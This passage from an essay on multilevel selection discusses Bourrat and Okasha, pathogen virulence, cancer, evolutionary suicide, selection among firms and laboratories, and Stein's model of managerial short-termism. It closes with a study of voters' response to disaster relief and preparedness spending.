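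The thirtieth generation is more difficult to reconcile with Bourrat's view. Almost the whole population descends from group 1, which began with more cooperators, yet only 3% of the population cooperates. Over the same thirty generations, defectors do better if we count individuals, but the group that was more cooperative at the start does better if we count groups. One can reply that group 1 stopped being cooperative long before then, so its success doesn't count as the success of cooperative groups. Bourrat's own example avoids the problem because each group contains only one type.

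Mixing the groups can reverse the long-run result. Suppose that in every generation all the offspring are pooled, 36% of them join groups made up entirely of their own type, and the rest spread at random over large groups. With 36%, the average share of cooperators is higher in cooperators' groups than in other individuals' groups by the same margin as in the original two groups, so the overall share of cooperators is again 0.563 after the first generation. Because regrouping restores this margin every generation, the overall share reaches 0.76 after five generations, 0.90 after ten and 0.98 after twenty. If all the offspring spread at random instead, it falls to 0.33, 0.16 and 0.02 at the same points.

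The result also depends on how long each set of groups lasts. If half the population cooperates at the start, groups that dissolve after five generations pass on a population with 68% cooperators. Groups that dissolve after thirteen generations pass on a smaller share of cooperators than they began with, so the next groups start from a worse position, however much they vary.

### Okasha's reply and Bourrat's refinement

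Okasha defends selection at higher levels against a more general argument, which he calls the supervenience argument. According to this argument, a group's traits and fitness depend entirely on the traits of its members. So whenever a group trait seems to make a group succeed, the real causes are at the level of the members, and selection on groups is only a by-product of what happens there.

Okasha (2012), in *Emergence, Hierarchy, and Top-Down Causation in Evolutionary Biology*, argues that a group's traits can depend on a lower-level process without that process being lower-level *selection*. For example, a herd of deer may be fast because fast deer escaped predators and slow deer didn't. Selection among deer then explains the herd's speed without any selection among herds. The division of labour in an insect colony also depends on what each worker does, but it may exist because colonies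 that had it did better than colonies that lacked it, rather than because specialised workers outbred other workers. For Okasha, the question that matters to biologists is whether selection has shaped the colony as a unit, and the colony's dependence on its insects doesn't answer that.

Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, replies that fitness is a long-run rate of growth. If group size is limited, members can keep multiplying only by filling more and more groups. Altruists therefore couldn't take over a population while groups of altruists died out. Bourrat concludes that the fitness of groups and the fitness of their members cannot vary independently, so selection at one level is never independent of selection at the other in the strong sense.

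He allows an exception for collectives that can grow without limit, and gives species as a possible example. Species were his test case in 2015. The argument from group size doesn't cover them, so that case has to rest on changing environments. The argument also doesn't cover the two groups in the table, which never stop growing.

Even where group size is limited, Bourrat's reply only partly answers Okasha's point. In the long run, counting deer may give the same result as counting herds, and counting insects the same result as counting colonies, but the history that explains the trait still differs between the two cases.

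Bourrat does defend a weaker kind of independence, in which one could change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other, while accepting that groups consist of nothing but their members. He uses an example with two groups of two members each to show that the usual methods fail this requirement. The members have trait values of 1 and 2 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other, and each leaves as many offspring as its trait value. He then lowers the trait of one member of the second group from 2 to 1 but keeps its number of offspring at 2. In the Price equation, the strength of selection within that group falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the strength of selection between groups rises from 0.5 to 1, because the change also lowers the group's average trait value. Contextual analysis, the regression that many field biologists use, fails for a similar reason.

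His alternative is to measure a member's trait first in isolation and then in the group. Woodlice dry out more slowly when they cluster together. A woodlouse's resistance to drying out when alone belongs to the individual level, and any extra resistance it gains in the cluster belongs to the group level. In his numerical example, changing one member's isolated value halves the strength of selection on individuals without changing selection on groups. The method passes only when he divides the trait this way, and fails if he divides the number of offspring instead. It also requires measuring a member outside its group, which is harder to do meaningfully for a liver cell than for a woodlouse.

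### What the time argument changes in practice

If Bourrat is right, biologists can keep using multilevel selection models, which he himself says are reasonable and useful, but they cannot infer two separate forces from two opposite results. Anyone who claims that two levels conflict should give the period and environment for each count, and check whether the conflict remains when both counts cover the same period.

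The right remedy also depends on whether the conflict is between levels or between the short run and the long run. If a practice helps a lineage now but harms it later, counting over a longer period reveals the harm. Counting for longer would not help the cooperators in the two-group example, who need the membership of the groups to change regularly.

Counting a variant's copies over a longer period does not change how selection acts now. A variant that leaves more copies today will spread today, even if its line will eventually die out. In disease, cancer and some models of extinction, short-run selection therefore destroys the conditions it depends on.

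### Short-sighted evolution in pathogens

Microbes multiply inside a host and also have to spread to new hosts. A mutant may multiply well but spread very badly. Levin and Bull (1994), in *Short-sighted evolution and the virulence of pathogenic microorganisms*, proposed that some microbes harm their hosts as an accidental result of mutation and selection inside the body.

Bacterial meningitis is a likely example. The bacteria usually live harmlessly in the nose and throat and spread from there. A mutant that can enter the blood and the membranes around the brain can multiply there with few competitors, but it can't easily spread to another person. It may kill the host and itself, while the bacteria in other people's throats are unaffected. Poliovirus spreads from the gut, so it likewise gains no new hosts by invading the nerves and paralysing someone. HIV may be another example, because most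 transmission probably happens early in an infection, so changes that the virus accumulates in later years are less likely to reach anyone else.

Short-sighted evolution is only one possible reason for a disease to be deadly. Ebert and Bull (2008) note that biologists no longer rule out high virulence as an evolutionary optimum. Suppose a mild strain infects one new person every ten days for thirty days, and a harsh strain infects one every four days but for only sixteen days, because it kills or disables people sooner. The mild strain infects three people and the harsh one four, so selection between hosts also favours the harsh strain. A microbe may also be deadly because it has only recently entered a new species, as Ebert and Bull suggest for Ebola and rabies, or because a trait that evolved for some other purpose happens to do damage.

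To show short-sighted evolution, a researcher would have to find that the microbes in the damaged tissue differ genetically from those that spread to other hosts, and that the difference helped them multiply in that tissue. If ordinary throat bacteria enter the blood by chance, the patient is just as ill, but selection inside the host did not cause the illness.

### Cancer as selection among cells

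The evidence is much stronger for cancer. Cells in a body acquire mutations, some of which make them divide faster or survive signals that would normally kill them, and their daughter cells inherit the mutations. This meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Researchers can use genetic sequencing to reconstruct a tumour's branching family tree. Drug treatment often kills most of a tumour but leaves resistant cells, which grow back.

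Nearly all tumour cell lineages die with the patient. Over a few months, the tumour's cells are far fitter than their neighbours, but over a century they leave no descendants. This fits Bourrat's account well, since the same lineage counts as fit over one period and unfit over the other. But the lineage's eventual extinction does not help the patient.

Selection among organisms has produced defences against cancer, but it acts weakly on diseases that occur after people have had their children, and most cancers occur later in life. Each new body also starts from a single cell, so tumours don't normally pass from parent to child.

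A few cancers can survive the death of their host by spreading to other animals. One tumour of dogs spreads through mating, and has outlived the dog in which it began by thousands of years. Another passes between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other, and has caused steep declines in their numbers. These cancers could still die out if they ran out of hosts.

### Evolutionary suicide

Evolutionary suicide is the extinction of a population through the spread of a trait that selection favours within it. A small change to the cooperation example produces it. Suppose there is a single well-mixed group in which a defector leaves 0.8 + 4*p* offspring and a cooperator leaves 0.3 + 4*p*, where *p* is the share of cooperators. A group of cooperators leaves 4.3 offspring per head and grows quickly. Defectors always leave half an offspring more than cooperators, so they take over. When the share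 of cooperators falls below about 6%, the average member leaves less than one offspring, and the population starts to shrink. Eventually everyone is a defector, each leaves 0.8 offspring, and the group dies out.

Other models produce the same outcome through competition for food. If bigger animals win contests but need more food, selection can keep increasing body size while the same land supports fewer and fewer animals. Once the population is small enough, it may die out because its members can't find mates or because of one bad winter.

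Laboratory experiments show that something close to this can happen. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation cooperatively. Its cells gather into a mound, where some become spores and many others die. In experiments reported in 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed normal strains with cheats, which make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal strains. They then put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. In some mixtures both strains persisted, in others only the cheats died out, and in others the cheats spread until the whole population went extinct.

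Evolutionary suicide is hard to establish in the wild. Declining populations usually face hunting, disease or habitat loss as well, and a researcher would have to show that the favoured trait, rather than one of these, caused the extinction. A population that went extinct this way would also leave no survivors to study, so the shortage of wild examples is only weak evidence that evolutionary suicide is rare.

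## Does competition between firms select what their members and society value?

Competition between firms selects slowly for profit, which only partly overlaps with what workers, customers and neighbours value. Economists can use firms' records to check how often poor performers fail. Employees also compete within each firm, and may be promoted for things that don't help it stay in business.

### The claim that markets weed out bad firms

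Economic theory usually assumes that firms maximise profit, and critics objected that real managers know too little to do so. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian replied that firms can succeed without that knowledge. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict which travellers will get far. In the same way, a firm may survive because it hit on a profitable practice by luck.

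In 1953, Milton Friedman went further than Alchian and argued that firms that fall far short of maximum profit are unlikely to last, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximised profit. That doesn't follow from Alchian's argument, because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. For example, if every bakery in a town throws away a tenth of its bread, the waste doesn't bankrupt any of them.

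The argument also holds only if firms' practices last. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that these lasting practices are routines, the settled ways in which a firm sets prices, hires people or chooses research projects. *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* (Bagg, 2017) describes how a profitable routine can spread when the firm attracts capital and expands, opens branches, produces spin-offs or is imitated. But if a firm changes its pricing rule every month, its results this year are weak evidence about the rule it will use next year.

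Bad firms also have to shrink or close, which a government bailout or a patient bank can prevent. Conditions have to stay the same for long enough too. Suppose two firms split a market equally, and the better one's sales gain 5% a year on its rival's. It needs 45 years to reach 90% of the market, or 12 years if it gains 20% a year. If technology or tastes change every decade, the firm gaining 5% a year won't reach 90% before conditions change, and the new conditions may favour its rival.

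### How closely survival follows productivity

The economist Chad Syverson reported in a 2011 survey that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. Quick and harsh selection would not leave so wide a gap. Giovanni Dosi and colleagues found in a 2015 study of manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States that productivity explained only a minor part of the differences in firms' growth. Changes in a firm's own productivity mattered more for growth than how it ranked against its rivals.

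Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied American plants that make nearly uniform goods, such as concrete and white bread, because they could measure these plants' physical output separately from prices. Less efficient plants closed more often, but demand for a plant's output affected its survival more than its efficiency did. They concluded that markets select on profitability rather than productivity.

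Market selection may not serve society, because firms can profit in ways that don't benefit it. The fish farms without filters, for instance, prospered at their neighbours' expense. A firm can also profit because it has few rivals or because customers can't judge what they are buying. Bagg concludes more generally that a practice can spread without benefiting society, and sometimes without benefiting anyone.

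### Campbell's argument about selection inside the firm

Even if the market selected perfectly among firms, employees wouldn't feel that selection directly. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out that firms receive profits and losses, while individuals generally receive only what the firm's accounts and pay scheme pass on to them. Suppose an engineer could save her company 5,000 dollars by fixing a colleague's design, and that her share plan would give her 5 dollars of the saving. If the fix also cuts her chance of a promotion worth 20,000 dollars by five percentage points, her expected loss is 1,000 dollars. She would be better off leaving the design alone, even though the company would benefit from the fix.

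The psychologist Donald Campbell generalised this argument in a 1994 chapter, "How Individual and Face-to-Face-Group Selection Undermine Firm Selection in Organizational Evolution". He argued that at two levels below the firm, individuals advance by doing what helps their own careers, and small groups who work side by side protect their common interests, whether or not the firm benefits. An entry on the Principia Cybernetica Web that builds on his work suggests that people probably have an innate fear of ostracism and find hostility from those they see every day painful. The same fear can make a crew work hard or slack off. At Western Electric's Hawthorne plant in the early 1930s, observers saw men who wired telephone equipment punch colleagues on the arm for working too fast.

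Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, add that similar systems tend to compete in ways that make total losses exceed total gains, which prevents the best result for the group. By that reasoning, colleagues with the same job who want the same promotion are the most likely to harm each other.

Campbell's analogy with biology is weakest where firms have someone in charge. A group of animals can't change the terms on which its members compete, but an owner can change the pay scheme, much as Muir changed the terms for his hens when he selected whole cages. In *Selection-based Learning*, Henderson and Stern describe two schools of thought. One treats managers as the main agents of evolution because they decide which products to keep, and the other emphasises the market, which determines which firms survive. They argue that the two processes are tightly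 interwoven. A manager who drops products that customers don't want brings selection inside the firm into line with selection by the market. But a manager may also keep a failing product to protect their career, because cancelling it would mean admitting a mistake.

### Promotion contests and forced ranking

Under forced ranking, a supervisor must put a fixed share of the staff in each grade, so one person's high grade leaves fewer for everyone else. An employee can then rise by working harder or by making colleagues look worse.

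Johannes Berger, Christine Harbring and Dirk Sliwka (2013) tested forced ranking in a laboratory experiment where supervisors graded workers and the grades determined bonuses. Productivity was about 6 to 12% higher when supervisors had to spread their grades out than when they could grade as they liked. But forced ranking did harm when workers also had a simple way to sabotage one another. Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm (2010) found a similar result among people who prepared letters for posting. A prize for the best performer raised effort only if participants couldn't misreport each other's work. When they could, they misreported more often if there was a prize, and they worked less because they expected others to misreport their work.

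In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) had acquaintances play an investment game, in which one player hands over money and depends on the other to return some of it. Players were more willing to hand over money when they competed for rewards, whether within their own group or against other groups. But competition within the group made players less trustworthy than either no competition or competition with other groups.

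These experiments test incentives, but Campbell's argument also requires selection. People who undermine their colleagues must rise, stay, and pass their habits on to those they hire. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show that, and over a long career sabotage might even hurt the saboteur, because colleagues have time to discover it.

### Competition between firms and trust among workers

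Competition between firms may encourage trust among workers. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, report that workers trust people more where firms compete harder. They were testing cultural group selection, the theory that cooperative norms spread because groups that have them grow, outlast other groups or attract imitators. Francois explains in the University of British Columbia's *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* that in competitive markets, employers who can't get workers to cooperate are likely to lose out to those who can.

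The manuscript *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* presents four kinds of evidence. The first comes from 614 American workers who answered a survey in 2004. The researchers measured competition in each worker's industry by the share of sales that didn't go to the 50 largest firms, which was 87% for used-car dealers and 1.2% for makers of chocolate from cacao. Where this share was 10 percentage points higher, workers were 1.9 percentage points more likely to say that people can usually be trusted, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and other differences.

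The second comes from banking reform. From the mid-1970s, American states let in banks from other states, at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust barely moved for three years after a state's reform and then began to rise. Francois and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, trust rose by 1.6 percentage points for each year since the reform. Ten years at that rate would add 16 points, a surprisingly large effect for a change in banking law.

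The German data follow the same people between 2003 and 2013, and about a quarter of the observations involve someone who changed industry. Moving to an industry that was 0.1 more competitive, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a rise of 4.5 percentage points in the chance of trusting others. People who stayed in their industry showed almost no change in trust on average. (The 4.5-point figure uses the slope in the manuscript's graph, 0.450. The text has 0.045, which does not fit the reported statistical error.)

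The fourth is a laboratory experiment in Paris. Two players each received 10 euros and chose how much to put in a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5 and split it equally, so each euro put in returned only 75 cents to the player who gave it. If both gave everything, each ended with 15 euros, but a player who gave nothing while the partner gave everything ended with 17.50, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In the competitive version, a pair collected from its pool only if it had put in at least as much as another pair. If everyone else gave everything, a player who gave nothing kept 10 euros and collected nothing from the pool, so it was better to give. If nobody else gave, giving still lost money. Competition therefore turned the dilemma into something close to a stag hunt.

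Players met a new partner in each of 19 rounds. Without competition, the median contribution started at around 2 euros and fell well below 1. With competition, it started below 5 and soon rose above 6, where it stayed until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of the players in the competitive version said that people can be trusted, compared with 51% of the others. A large contribution raised a player's trust by the same amount whether it came from the partner, which increased the player's earnings, or from the rival pair, which reduced them. Francois and colleagues infer that players were learning what other people are like, rather than feeling grateful for the money.

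The experiment is good evidence that rivalry between groups can make cooperation within them profitable. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes a similar experiment in which cooperation rose sharply and average earnings also rose. But the Paris experiment did not test selection, because no pair went bankrupt and nobody copied a successful pair's habits. The surveys don't test it either, because they don't follow any firm's norms through growth, imitation or closure. Banking reform might have raised trust by making credit or jobs easier to get. The Germans who changed industry also chose to do so, although the researchers found that an earlier rise in trust did not predict a move to a more competitive industry.

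The effect of competition also depends on who competes with whom. Bauernschuster, Falck and Große (2010) made investors compete for the chance to be trusted with a return, and the people who received the money became less trustworthy. The researchers suggest that recipients saw a large investment as a bid rather than a kindness. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* likewise concludes from earlier work that the effect of competition on moral behaviour depends on the institutions around it. So the Paris result and the sabotage experiments are compatible. An airline that is in a price war and also ranks its cabin crews against each other exposes them to both pressures, and neither line of research shows which would have the stronger effect.

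Cooperation among colleagues isn't always good for outsiders. A sales team whose members trust each other may be better at misleading customers.

### How selection for publications could degrade science

Laboratories compete for jobs, grants and students rather than profit, and they do so largely by publishing. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that this competition can make research methods worse even if every scientist is honest. Methods vary between laboratories, some lead to more publications than others, and students learn methods from their supervisors, so Lewontin's three conditions hold. The paper opens with an older warning from the same Donald Campbell that people tend to corrupt any measure once decisions depend on it.

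Their model has 100 laboratories. Each has a power *W*, which is the chance that it correctly detects a true effect, and an effort *e* between 1 and 100, which stands for how rigorous its work is. In each period, the model runs as follows:

1. Each laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(*e*), because careful work takes longer.
2. It tests a hypothesis that has a 10% chance of being true. If the hypothesis is false, the laboratory still gets a positive result with probability *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*) × *e*).
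3. It can publish any new positive result and no new negative one.
4. One laboratory closes, the oldest of ten drawn at random. Then the most successful of another random ten founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes.

Putting numbers into the first three steps shows why carelessness spreads. With power at 0.8:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
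| **Studies started per 100 periods** | 62.5 | 76.5 | 100 |
| **Chance that a false hypothesis tests positive** | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| **Publications per 100 periods** | 7.8 | 19.9 | 68.0 |
| **Publications that are true** | 5.0 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| **Share of publications that are false** | 36% | 69% | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It also publishes more true results, because it works faster, but readers cannot tell its 8 true results from its 60 false ones. In the simulations, every laboratory began with an effort of 75. Over a million periods, average effort fell nearly to the bottom of its range, and most published findings became false. When Smaldino and McElreath instead held effort constant and let power change, power and false positives both rose until every test was positive. They call that case unrealistic because no laboratory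 could get away with it.

They then added replication, which means repeating published studies. A replication earned half as much credit as a new result, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Replications rose from 1% of laboratories' studies to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

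A simpler version of the model, without evolution, shows why. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average because the careless ones got caught. But some careless laboratories escaped by luck, and they had the best records. The best of ten laboratories founds each new one, so the outcome depends much more on the top performers than on the average. A punishment that leaves most careless people worse off can still fail if the few who escape it train the next generation.

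The model's conclusion depends a good deal on its assumptions. Smaldino and McElreath say that it holds if negative results are harder to publish or if cutting effort raises output, and that they did not test how sensitive it is to every assumption. Their real-world evidence is a set of 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no detectable change over the period. Power therefore failed to improve despite decades of complaint, but the reviews don't show the decline that the model predicts. The flat trend would fit the model only if standards had already reached the bottom by 1960 or some other pressure was holding them up.

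Later work suggests that the decline isn't inevitable. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2021) built a similar model in which laboratories can also spend effort on theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. In that model, careful methods can survive even without replication. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at psychology papers that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results. Only 44% of these supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of the gap may exist because researchers use the new format for riskier ideas, but the publication rule very likely matters too. Chris Fraley and colleagues (2022) also found that sample sizes in social and personality psychology grew between 2011 and 2019, after a series of failed replications in the field.

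### Does it help to call any of this Darwinian?

Bagg accepts, for the sake of argument, that every social practice of interest is an adaptation in Darwin's sense, but he thinks social scientists would rarely learn much from saying so. A biologist asking what a trait is for can check a short list of functions, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting mates. A social practice may spread because it is profitable, prestigious, appealing or merely common, so the same question has too many possible answers, and researchers can seldom run experiments to choose between them. People also know their own societies well, so they have usually thought of the plausible answers already. For example, they can explain why companies buy a more efficient machine without using Darwin's theory.

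The work on markets mostly supports him. Alchian's point that successful firms needn't have clever managers came from thinking about selection, and Bagg credits it with making economists humbler. But economists found out which practices help firms survive by using ordinary economics and data on prices, output and closures. We don't need a Darwinian account to understand forced ranking either, since anyone who has worked in an office can see why it might lead people to undermine a rival.

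The trust study is a harder case for Bagg because cultural group selection produced a hypothesis that wasn't obvious. The theory led Francois and colleagues to predict that fierce competition makes workers less selfish, and to look for this effect, when many people would guess the opposite. But the study has not shown that selection among firms is the cause, which is the problem with evidence that Bagg describes.

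The model of bad science is the best counterexample. If carelessness spread only because scientists respond to incentives, a heavy enough penalty for failed replications should make them careful. In a population where the most successful laboratories train the next generation, it may not, because the average penalty falls on laboratories that weren't going to have successors anyway. Seeing this practical difference requires thinking about populations, but one good case doesn't refute a claim that such cases are rare. Bagg himself recommends this kind of thinking to reformers. He argues that they should change the conditions that make a harmful practice succeed, because persuading individuals to give it up won't stop it if someone else will take it up and prosper.

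### Harré's framework for firms that use AI

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, tries to combine selection within and between firms in one theory. He applies the Price equation to performance at work, with departments or companies as the groups. He combines this with the economist Masahiko Aoki's view of the firm as a set of linked games in which each department responds to what the others do. He draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources to describe a firm's rules, which change the payoffs in those games and so can align individual success more closely with the firm's.

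Harré's account adds AI systems as members of the firm. It splits selection within groups into a part for people and a part for AI systems, and includes terms for how the success of one is related to the performance of the other. Suppose salespeople win promotion by using a pricing program that closes deals quickly but drives customers away within a year. The salespeople do well and the program spreads with them, although it performs badly for the firm. Someone who analysed people and software separately could miss this.

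This framework has not yet been tested. Harré offers case studies to show its explanatory power, but the Price equation is a mathematical identity, so it would fit any firm. A test would need a prediction that could fail, for example that a given change in pay will alter which programs a firm keeps.

The equation as Harré states it also has no separate term for learning. If every employee learns a better method at the same rate, and nobody leaves or gains influence over anyone else, performance rises but every term in the equation stays at zero. Fuller versions of the Price equation include a term for such changes, and Dosi's results suggest that it may be one of the larger terms for real firms.

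## Do markets and elections reward short time horizons?

Markets and elections can reward short or long time horizons. They tend to reward short ones when investors or voters see today's results but not the harm that will follow from them, or when someone can lose their position after one bad year, before a good decision pays off. Short horizons probably harm firms, but less than popular accounts suggest, and the very largest listed firms may avoid the harm.

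### Stein's model

People who doubt that stock markets make managers short-sighted usually argue that share prices reflect future profits. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains, even a trader who sells within a week, long before a modernised plant pays off, gains from the company's investment, because the share price rises as soon as other investors expect the profits.

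Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this argument fails when investors can't see the investment. His model works as follows:

1. A firm's natural earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a passing part, which is luck. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, not even the manager.
2. The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by an amount *b*, which lowers next year's by *c*(*b*). She might cut back on customer service, for example. The first dollar costs 1 + *r* next year, where *r* is the return shareholders require. Each further dollar costs more because she has to give up better projects, so the firm is worth most when *b* is zero.
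3. Investors see only reported earnings. They correct for the boost they expect and use the result to forecast later years. If earnings come in one dollar higher than expected, they raise their forecast for every later year by *α* dollars, which adds *α*/*r* to the firm's market value.
4. Each year the manager sells a fraction *π* of her shares and keeps the rest. *π* can also stand for the chance of a takeover that forces her to sell.

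She keeps borrowing from next year until one more dollar no longer pays, which happens when

*c*′(*b*) = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*)

where *c*′(*b*) is the cost next year of the last dollar borrowed. If she never sells, *π* is zero, the right side is 1 + *r*, and she borrows nothing.

Suppose *r* is 10%, *π* is 5% and *α* is 0.25. Then *c*′(*b*) is 1.30, so she gives up every hidden project that returns less than 30%, although shareholders would want any that returns more than 10%. If *c*(*b*) is 1.1*b* + 0.01*b*², in millions of dollars, she borrows $10.1 million and loses $12.2 million one year later. That loss has a present value of $11.1 million, so each year's borrowing wastes about $1 million.

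Investors expect the borrowing and allow for it, so the share price is correct. But the manager can't gain by stopping. If she stopped for a year, investors would still correct for the boost they expected and mistake her honest figures for bad news. They would cut their forecast for every later year by 2.5 million, and the firm's market value would fall by about 25 million. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would prefer no borrowing and no suspicion, but if investors trusted the figures, the manager would have a reason to inflate them.

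The model also explains some facts that the economist Michael Jensen had cited against short-termism. Share prices tend to rise when firms announce more investment. A manager who rejects every project with a return below 30% announces only very good ones, so investors should welcome them. Jensen also pointed to start-ups such as Genentech, which had high share prices and no profits. A start-up's current earnings reveal little about its future, so *α* is close to zero. In the example, this lowers the hurdle from 30% to 16%.

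Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a chip maker that invested in young technology firms whose losses didn't appear in its own income statement. In 1985 a new accounting standard required the company to include them. Its investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research spending kept growing. The timing fits the model, but this is only one company, and it could have had other reasons to cut back.

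### Evidence from executives and firms

Many financial executives admit that they would put short-term earnings ahead of economic value. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004) surveyed 401 of them and interviewed another 20. In the survey, 78% said they would give up economic value to report smooth earnings, and a majority would not start a worthwhile project if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast. According to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the researchers had expected accounting adjustments, but the executives said they changed real business decisions instead.

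In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, the same three researchers claim that firms lose more value by chasing earnings targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the period. A survey is a weak basis for estimating that loss, because executives who say they would sacrifice some value may mean a very small amount.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared the behaviour of listed American firms with that of private firms of similar size in the same industry between 2001 and 2011. Private firms usually have a few owners who also manage them, so a weak quarter should matter less. The matched sample contained 2,595 listed firms and 1,476 private ones.

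| | Private firms | Listed firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Average yearly investment, as a share of assets** | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| **Extra investment when sales growth is 10 points higher, as a share of assets** | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Asker and colleagues tested short-termism against two other explanations, that private firms overinvest and that listed managers prefer a quiet life. They used the sensitivity of share prices to earnings news, which corresponds roughly to *α* in Stein's model. Where prices didn't react to earnings news, listed and private firms responded equally to new opportunities. The more strongly prices reacted, the less listed firms responded, while private firms' behaviour didn't change. This is the study's best evidence for short-termism, because a preference for a quiet life wouldn't produce that pattern.

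Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025) quotes the banker Jamie Dimon and the investor Warren Buffett, who argued in 2018 that patient firms avoid the stock market. If so, the gap between listed and unlisted firms would reflect which firms choose to list, rather than what listing does to them. But Asker and colleagues also followed firms that went public without raising new money, and these firms invested less and responded less to opportunities after listing.

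The results may not hold for the largest listed firms, which matter most to the economy. About 71% of the matched listed firms came from the smallest tenth of listed firms, and the largest tenth responded more to investment opportunities than the private firms did. The data also leave out research spending, and the typical firm in both groups invested little in a given year, so the averages depend on the firms that invested heavily.

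Other evidence is mixed. Asker and colleagues cite Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, who found that firms cut investment, research and advertising when their managers were about to become free to sell shares. That study is close to a direct test of *π*. Asker and colleagues also cite Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan, who found that manufacturers did not become more productive after investors took them private. One might expect productivity to rise if the stock market had been holding these firms back.

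### The sceptics

The economist Steven Kaplan argued in 2018 that critics had been predicting harm from short-termism for nearly forty years. If they had been right, American firms would have run short of good investments and their profits would have fallen, but profits were close to record levels. The legal scholar Mark Roe points to companies such as Amazon, which made little profit for most of its first two decades while investors bid up its shares. He adds that American companies' research spending has risen over the long run.

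These arguments show that stock markets can value distant profits, but they don't refute Stein's narrower claim, because Amazon's investors knew that it was spending heavily to grow. High profits don't refute his claim either, since a firm can pass up many 20% projects and still do well, and weak competition can also raise profits.

Aghion and Stein (2008) suggest why Amazon and a mature manufacturer may face different pressures. A firm can focus on increasing its sales or its profit margins, and investors can watch either. If investors watch sales growth, a manager who cares about the share price will pursue growth, which gives investors good reason to keep watching it. The same applies to margins. Two managers who care equally about their share price may therefore plan over very different periods.

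### Would fewer reports help?

In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, proposed letting listed companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* says the aim is to reduce short-term market pressure, and notes that companies could still release quarterly results. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) gives early 2027 as the date for final rules on the SEC's main proposals.

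It is unclear from Stein's model whether less frequent reporting would reduce short-termism. Managers would have fewer occasions to impress investors, but each report may matter more.

The evidence on whether frequent reporting reduces investment is also mixed. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam studied American firms that moved to more frequent reporting between 1950 and 1970, and found a large fall in investment. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal studied Britain, which introduced quarterly updates in 2007, and found no clear effect on investment. The British updates could be brief and contain few figures, which may explain the difference.

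Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014. Many British companies still report quarterly because investors want them to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026), and academic studies have found no major differences in performance at those that stopped. The SEC's proposed change would also be optional, so it may have little effect on investment.

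### Voters, disaster relief and preparedness

Politicians face a similar problem when they spend on preventing disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. It counted spending in the three years before each election and adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Doubling disaster relief in a county raised the incumbent party's share of the vote by about 0.3 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on the vote.

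Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties where the incumbent party had done one percentage point better at the previous election received 1.8% more relief, but preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness is worth:

- A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost 6.7 million dollars.
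- It reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or 49.4 million dollars.
- Each dollar therefore saved about 7.37 dollars in one cycle.
- The benefits continue in later cycles. With 4% interest a year, and protection that loses 6% of its effect a year, they add up to about 15 dollars.

Given the study's margin of error, the saving in one cycle could range from about 1.60 to 13 dollars. Healy and Malhotra also point out that their estimate is an average. If governments choose the most urgent projects first, the next dollar spent will save less. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives expert estimates of 4 to 15 dollars, so extra spending would probably still pay for itself.

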